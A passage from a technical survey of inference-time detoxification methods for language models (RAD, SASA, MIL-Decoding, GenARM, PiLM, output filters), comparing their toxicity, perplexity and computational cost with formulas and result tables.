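| DeStein | Perspective scores and a linear classifier per head | No | Attention heads |
| DSCD | Safe and unsafe answers | No | Hidden states of several layers |
| TIDE | Perspective scores, for tuning | Yes, Perspective | Input embeddings |
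| CausalDetox | Toxic and non-toxic pairs | No | Attention heads |

Self-debiasing comes closest to working without a classifier, because it alone needs neither labels nor a separate scorer. It depends on what the base model learned about toxicity in pretraining. Schick and colleagues measured this by asking models whether a text contained a given kind of abuse and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". With Perspective's scores as the reference, the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. GPT-2 XL was right 72.7% of the time, and the largest model tested, Google's T5 with 11 billion parameters, was right 87.3% of the time. A small model may therefore have learned too little about toxicity to steer itself.

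The way a model identifies toxicity can also be biased. Schick and colleagues tested self-debiasing on three smaller models with CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model rates the more stereotyped of two sentences as more likely. An unbiased model would score 50%. Self-debiasing improved the overall score of all three models but worsened the score for sexual orientation in each, in one case from 67.9% to 77.4%. The researchers suggest that the method worked poorly on some pairs because both sentences were prejudiced, such as "You can't trust gay guys at all" and the same sentence about straight men.

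Removing abuse from the training data could weaken this knowledge, as Welbl and colleagues found when filtering made their toxicity classifier less accurate. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested the reverse by adding increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, to the pretraining data. When the researchers steered 30 attention heads away from toxicity, some 4chan text made the steered model less toxic than one trained without it, but too much made it more toxic again.

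## Reward models and output filters, 2021 to 2026

Other researchers kept a trained classifier but used it in ways that need far less computation than PPLM. Most of their methods are trained on the same Jigsaw comments as DExperts, so they can reproduce the same labelling errors. Some rate candidate tokens during generation, as GeDi and FUDGE do. Others leave generation unchanged and reject text that the classifier rates as toxic.

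### RAD: a reward model for a short list of tokens

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, introduced RAD, which rates only the base model's 20 or 50 most likely next tokens. A reward model, here trained on toxicity labels, scores the text once with each candidate added. RAD then draws the next token from

softmax( z + β · ρ )

where z holds the candidates' logits, ρ their rewards between 0 and 1, and β is the control strength. This multiplies each candidate's probability by e^(βρ) before rescaling. In the referee example, with the non-toxic ratings as rewards and β at 10, "fair" rises to 88%, "loud" falls to 12% and "idiot" drops to about one in 23,000.

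Deng and Raffel also tested β at 100 and above. At 100, a gap of 0.01 between two tokens' rewards multiplies the odds between them by 2.7, and the gap of 0.15 between "fair" and "loud" would multiply the odds by about three million. At such settings, the text stays fluent only if harmless candidates get almost identical rewards.

The reward model is the smallest GPT-2 with a new output layer, so it can reuse its stored results for the earlier text and process only one token per candidate. For a 20-token continuation with 20 candidates per step, this cuts the number of tokens to process from 4,200 to 400, even before counting the prompt.

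Like FUDGE, RAD trains on every opening of every labelled comment. For a comment of l tokens, the loss is

L = Σ_t t · (r_t − y)² / (1 + 2 + … + l)

where r_t is the prediction after t tokens and y is the comment's label. In a five-token comment, the full text counts for a third of the loss and the first token for a fifteenth. The label can be any number from 0 to 1, so RAD can learn from the comments that divided the raters, which DExperts left out.

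The table shows results for GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts with 20 candidates per step.

| Control strength β | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.384 | 0.257 | 11.31 |
| 10 | 0.265 | 0.076 | 12.54 |
| 50 | 0.183 | 0.014 | 13.06 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.005 | 13.70 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 19.97 |

Deng and Raffel rescored the older methods' text with the 2023 version of Perspective, which gave DExperts a toxicity probability of 0.021. RAD's toxicity probability was lower than that at β = 50 and above.

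RAD's lead in fluency is less clear. Deng and Raffel list DExperts at a perplexity of 32.41, but they took that figure from the 2021 test, where unsteered GPT-2 Large scored 25.45, compared with 11.31 in their own test. Relative to those baselines, DExperts raised perplexity by 27% and RAD at β = 50 raised it by 15%, a much smaller gap than the one between their raw scores.

Part of RAD's effect could also have come from sampling only from the top 20 tokens, a problem that also made the first PPLM test hard to interpret. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, largely settled this by running RAD with nucleus sampling. At β = 100 it still cut GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 0.191 to 0.033, so the reward model accounts for most of the reduction.

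Deng and Raffel calculate that RAD makes GPT-2 Large use 3.4 times as many arithmetic operations, but adds only 3% to LLaMA with 65 billion parameters. These figures don't measure running time, and copying the stored results for each candidate slows generation further. The same comparison lists PPLM at four times the normal computation, assuming one update per token, but PPLM's toxicity settings use ten.

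RAD worked less well on LLaMA. At β = 100, the largest model's toxicity probability fell from 0.215 to 0.081. Lowering it to 0.019 required β = 500, which nearly tripled perplexity, from 10.4 to 28.6. Deng and Raffel suspect that RAD did worse because LLaMA and GPT-2 split text into different tokens, so the reward model receives unfamiliar fragments.

### MIL-Decoding: finding the toxic word

In *MIL-Decoding*, Zhang and Wan (2023) used a much smaller network to rate the candidates. They trained it by multiple instance learning, a technique for data in which only groups are labeled, not their members. Here each group is a comment and its members are tokens. The network gives each token a toxicity score and predicts the comment's label from those scores alone, so it learns which tokens make a comment toxic without anyone marking them.

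Human raters scored toxicity from 0 to 2 and fluency from 1 to 5. MIL-Decoding reduced GPT-2 medium's toxicity from 0.52 to 0.09, the lowest of the methods tested, but fluency fell from 3.76 to 3.25. DExperts scored 0.16 for toxicity and 3.42 for fluency.

The automatic scores are harder to trust. Zhang and Wan report an expected maximum toxicity of 0.81 and a toxicity probability of 0.35 for unsteered GPT-2. Toxicity probability is usually defined as the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more, and under the usual definitions an average maximum of 0.81 requires that share to be at least 0.62.

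MIL-Decoding took 0.067 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.012 for GPT-2 alone and 0.478 for DExperts. By these figures, DExperts took about 40 times as long as GPT-2 alone, whereas Liu and colleagues measured two to four times as long. Much of the gap between MIL-Decoding and DExperts is therefore probably due to how the programs were run.

### One pass for every candidate

RAD's reward model still runs once per candidate. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, reduced this to one pass per generated token, as in an ordinary language model. Their version, RAD-Q, computes the reward of a candidate v as

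reward(v) = h·w + h·(W e_v)

where h is the reward model's vector for the text so far, e_v is the candidate's embedding, and training sets the vector w and the matrix W. The first term rates the existing text and the second estimates how much v would change that rating. Because h doesn't depend on v, a single pass supplies the rewards for the whole vocabulary.

This saving limits what the model can express. Its rewards can be laid out as a table with a row for every possible text and a column for every token. RAD-Q can only produce tables that combine no more patterns than the length of h. Troshin and colleagues give an example of a rule that could exceed this limit, one that forbids particular pairings of first name and surname but no surname by itself.

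In large parts of the table computed for the original RAD, the toxicity rewards needed fewer patterns than the limit allows. A RAD-Q model trained to imitate RAD's scores matched RAD's balance of toxicity and perplexity on GPT-2 Large and on Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training RAD-Q directly on the comments instead gave slightly less fluent text. The ranking also held when a toxicity classifier with public weights replaced Perspective.

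Another way to save memory is to build the guide out of the base model. In *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the anti-expert is the base model with 100 trained vectors in front of the prompt. Each token still requires a second full pass, but there are almost no extra weights to store. The reported toxicity probability is 0.115, compared with 0.128 for DExperts, but the DExperts figure dates from 2021, so the difference may come from the change of scorer.

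Newer reward models often learn from preferences rather than toxicity labels. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, trained theirs on pairs of chatbot answers in which people had marked the better one. The reward of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under the reward model, and training pushes the preferred answer's sum above the other's. The next token then comes from

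steered(w) ∝ p(w) · p_r(w)^(1/β)

where p_r is the reward model's distribution. Here a smaller β means stronger steering. The formula has the same form as DExperts without its anti-expert.

With a base model and a reward model of 7 billion parameters each, GenARM took 7.3 seconds to write 128 tokens. Transfer-Q, which looks ahead by writing a 20-token continuation for each of ten candidates, took 130.5 seconds, about 18 times as long. GPT-4 judged 300 answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and three other qualities, and preferred GenARM's in 66% of cases and Transfer-Q's in 28%. Transfer-Q perhaps did worse because its reward model had learned only from complete answers, and 20 tokens rarely complete an answer.

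### SASA: a classifier inside the base model

Ko and colleagues introduced self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA). Like PPLM, it uses a linear classifier on the base model's own hidden states, but it does so without gradients.

The preparation needs no training in the usual sense. Ko and colleagues ran about 2 million comments from Civil Comments through the base model and kept the hidden state of each comment's last token. They then computed the average for non-toxic comments, μ₁, the average for toxic ones, μ₂, and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the hidden states vary around those averages. If both groups follow a normal distribution, the best boundary between them is a flat surface with

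w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2

For a text with hidden state g, the margin m = w·(g − b)/‖w‖ measures its distance from the boundary. It is positive on the non-toxic side. During generation, SASA computes the margin for the text with each candidate added, turns the margins into shares s with the softmax function, and samples from

softmax( z + β · s )

Ko and colleagues prove that, for each token, this distribution maximises the average share minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the base model's distribution. The proof works with any score in place of s, so it supports RAD's formula equally well. It doesn't show that the margin is a good measure of toxicity, or that choosing the best distribution for each token gives the best text overall.

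If the margins in the referee example are 2 for "fair", 1 for "loud" and −2 for "idiot", the shares are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. With β at 10, the probabilities become 99.3%, 0.6% and 0.03%. "Loud" almost disappears even though it is on the non-toxic side, because SASA compares candidates with each other and not with the boundary. The paper's worked example shows the same effect. The base model gives "and" a probability of 58% and "even" 4%, and steering raises "even" to 99%.

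The next table compares SASA with RAD on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The provocative prompts are ones that consistently led several older models to write toxic text.

| Prompts | Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | No control | 0.323 | 0.190 | 5.14 |
| Non-toxic | RAD, β = 500 | 0.143 | 0.027 | 6.41 |
| Non-toxic | SASA, β = 100 | 0.146 | 0.035 | 7.34 |
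| Non-toxic | SASA, β = 500 | 0.101 | 0.021 | 7.59 |
| Provocative | No control | 0.870 | 0.974 | 5.28 |
| Provocative | RAD, β = 500 | 0.481 | 0.499 | 7.33 |
| Provocative | SASA, β = 500 | 0.426 | 0.447 | 7.20 |

On non-toxic prompts, SASA can reach lower toxicity than RAD, but at equal toxicity SASA raises perplexity by 43% and RAD by 25%. On provocative prompts, SASA has slightly lower toxicity and perplexity.

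Much of the toxicity that remains after SASA is swearing. On the provocative prompts, SASA lowered Perspective's identity attack score from 0.249 to 0.017, but its profanity score only from 0.929 to 0.380. Also banning 403 words cut the toxicity probability from 0.447 to 0.080. So a word list that does little by itself can be a useful addition, though this one also raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7.

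Ko and colleagues describe SASA as self-detoxification because it has no external reward model. It still depends on labelled comments, and the classifier's accuracy kept improving up to about 500,000 of them. SASA counts a comment as toxic if even one rater called it toxic. This rule is stricter than that of DExperts and puts about 600,000 comments in the toxic class instead of 160,000. One rater who mistakes a dialect for abuse can therefore mislabel a comment.

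The linear classifier takes almost no computation to run, but it needs the base model's hidden state after each candidate to compute the margin. The base model therefore has to process every candidate that nucleus sampling allows. The measured delay was still modest. A run took 3.1 hours instead of 2.9 with Llama 2, and 2.9 instead of 2.1 with GPT-2 Large. The delay may have been small because a GPU can process the candidates in parallel, and the pass for the chosen candidate can also serve as the next step of generation. RAD took 5.6 and 5.5 hours, but it was run without the reuse of stored results that makes it efficient.

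### PiLM: predicting the outcome of the updates

PPLM's gradient computation can also be done before generation. In *Plug-in Language Model*, Yang, Ma and Cheng (2024) trained a two-layer network to predict how the key-value cache should change.

The training examples came from a slower version of the method. After every ten tokens, this version generated 100 possible continuations, scored them with a public toxicity classifier and adjusted the cache to make the better-scoring ones more likely. The small network then learned to map each original cache to its adjusted version, so generation with the trained network needs neither the classifier nor gradients.

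| Method | Toxicity score | Perplexity | Seconds for 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.28 | 15.9 | 1.39 |
| PPLM | 0.22 | 17.3 | 60.55 |
| PiLM, slow version | 0.19 | 14.3 | 21.39 |
| PiLM, predicted changes | 0.22 | 15.6 | 2.20 |

The fast version's text was as toxic as PPLM's, but it ran 27 times faster. PPLM was 44 times slower than GPT-2, close to the estimate of 42 forward passes per token. The toxicity test used only 100 prompts, with three texts generated for each, so small differences between the methods are unreliable.

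### Rejecting finished text

An output filter scores text after the base model has generated it normally. It can score a complete text, which is easier than scoring half a sentence, and it works with any model and any classifier. Welbl and colleagues' filter, which chose from at most four continuations, reduced toxicity far more than PPLM did.

Rejection also follows Bayes' rule exactly. If a program keeps drawing texts until the classifier accepts one, its output has the distribution p(x|a) from the first section, where a now means "accepted by the classifier". The method is slow only when acceptable texts are rare, so it is usually fast, because most texts are harmless.

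If the classifier rejects a share r of drafts, the average number of drafts needed is 1/(1 − r). If it rejected 2.6% of continuations, a rate that would account for GPT-2's score on non-toxic prompts, the average would be 1.03. If it also rejected a tenth of harmless texts by mistake, the average would rise to 1.14. For a prompt that leads to abuse nine times in ten, the average would be 10 even without such mistakes, so a practical filter needs a limit on the number of drafts and something to return when it reaches that limit.

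A system that always writes four drafts and keeps the best uses four times the computation of writing one, but the drafts can run in parallel, so the user waits little longer. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues found that GenARM gave better answers on a test of general quality than the best of 16 drafts, even though writing 16 drafts multiplied the base model's work by 16.

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, had a small model write the drafts, with corrections so that the result approximates what the large model would have produced. This cut the total time by up to 28%. They tested the method on mathematics and other reasoning problems, not on toxicity.

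Rejecting whole answers becomes less efficient as they get longer. If each stretch of 20 tokens has a 2.6% chance of containing abuse, about half of all 500-token answers contain some, and the program would write almost two full drafts per answer on average. Rejecting and rewriting each stretch separately would keep the extra work below 3%, but only if the standard for accepting a stretch is modest. CARDS, which rewrites short segments to obtain a high reward rather than just avoid a bad one, took 87 seconds to write 128 tokens, while GenARM took 7.3 seconds.

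### Checking text as it appears

A filter for finished text also delays the reply, since nobody can read it until the check is over. The alternative is to check the text as the model writes it and stop if the check finds a problem. A linear classifier on the base model's hidden states suits this well because, unlike SASA, it uses only the states that generation already produces.

Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, built such a check for reasoning models that repeat themselves until they run out of tokens. Their classifier uses the hidden state at each paragraph break. When it rates two long paragraphs in a row as repetitive, the program cuts the text, adds a short prompt and lets the model continue.

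One check took 4.95 milliseconds, and a 7-billion-parameter model took 39.16 milliseconds per token. With a check about every 32 tokens, the delay comes to

4.95 / (32 × 39.16) ≈ 0.4%

Xie and colleagues calculated this figure from the two timings and didn't measure the delay in a full run. Checking every token at the same speed would add about 13%. Most of that would be software overhead, because the classifier performs only one multiplication for each of the 3,584 numbers in the hidden state, about a two-millionth of the model's own work. The check took just as long with hidden states less than half that size. The check can also run alongside the next forward pass, adding practically no delay.

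Toxicity would be harder to control than repetition. Xie and colleagues could label their training examples automatically, by comparing paragraphs, whereas labelling toxicity needs human judgement. They could also wait for a second bad paragraph before acting, which prevents many false alarms, but one insult is enough to make a reply abusive. A program can't withdraw what the user has already read, and holding back each stretch of 32 tokens until the check is done would delay the start of the reply by about 1.3 seconds on this model.

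The costs of the main approaches compare as follows, with ordinary generation as 1.

| Approach | Relative cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 44 | Timed, GPT-2 medium |
| Best of four drafts | 4 | Computation; drafts can run in parallel |
| RAD, 20 candidates | 3.4 / 1.03 | Calculated, GPT-2 Large / LLaMA 65B |
| PiLM, predicted changes | 1.6 | Timed, GPT-2 medium |
| SASA | 1.4 / 1.07 | Timed, GPT-2 Large / Llama 2 7B |
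| Redrawing rejected text | 1.03 | Calculated for a 2.6% rejection rate, without the classifier |
| Linear check every 32 tokens | 1.004 | Calculated, 7-billion-parameter model |

Classification itself takes little compute. Much more goes to computing gradients, processing candidates that the program then discards, and running extra models that are large relative to the base model.

### Controls on top of safety training

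Most of these tests used models without safety training, unlike the assistants people now use. Ko and colleagues ran one test on a safety-trained model, Llama 3.1 Instruct with 8 billion parameters. It still produced at least one toxic continuation for 89% of the provocative prompts. SASA reduced this to 17%, compared with 45% for the untuned Llama 2. Ko and colleagues suggest that safety training makes toxicity easier to detect in a model's hidden states. But the two models differ in other ways too, and the test asked for continuations of abusive web text, which people don't normally request from an assistant.

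Training and steering can also replace each other. GenARM did about as well as a model trained directly on the same preferences, winning 48% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and losing 45%. With separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, a user can change the balance between the two without retraining. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) calculates the balance from a safety limit, so nobody has to tune it by hand.

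PPLM now serves mainly as a reference point. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, place it in the same family as MIL-Decoding and RAD. But gradients have made a limited return. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses a reward model's gradients to choose a few tokens that steer the text in a better direction, and applies them at only a small number of positions. Intervening this rarely can greatly reduce computation. If PPLM ran its ten updates at one token in fifty, it would average about 1.8 forward passes per token instead of 42.
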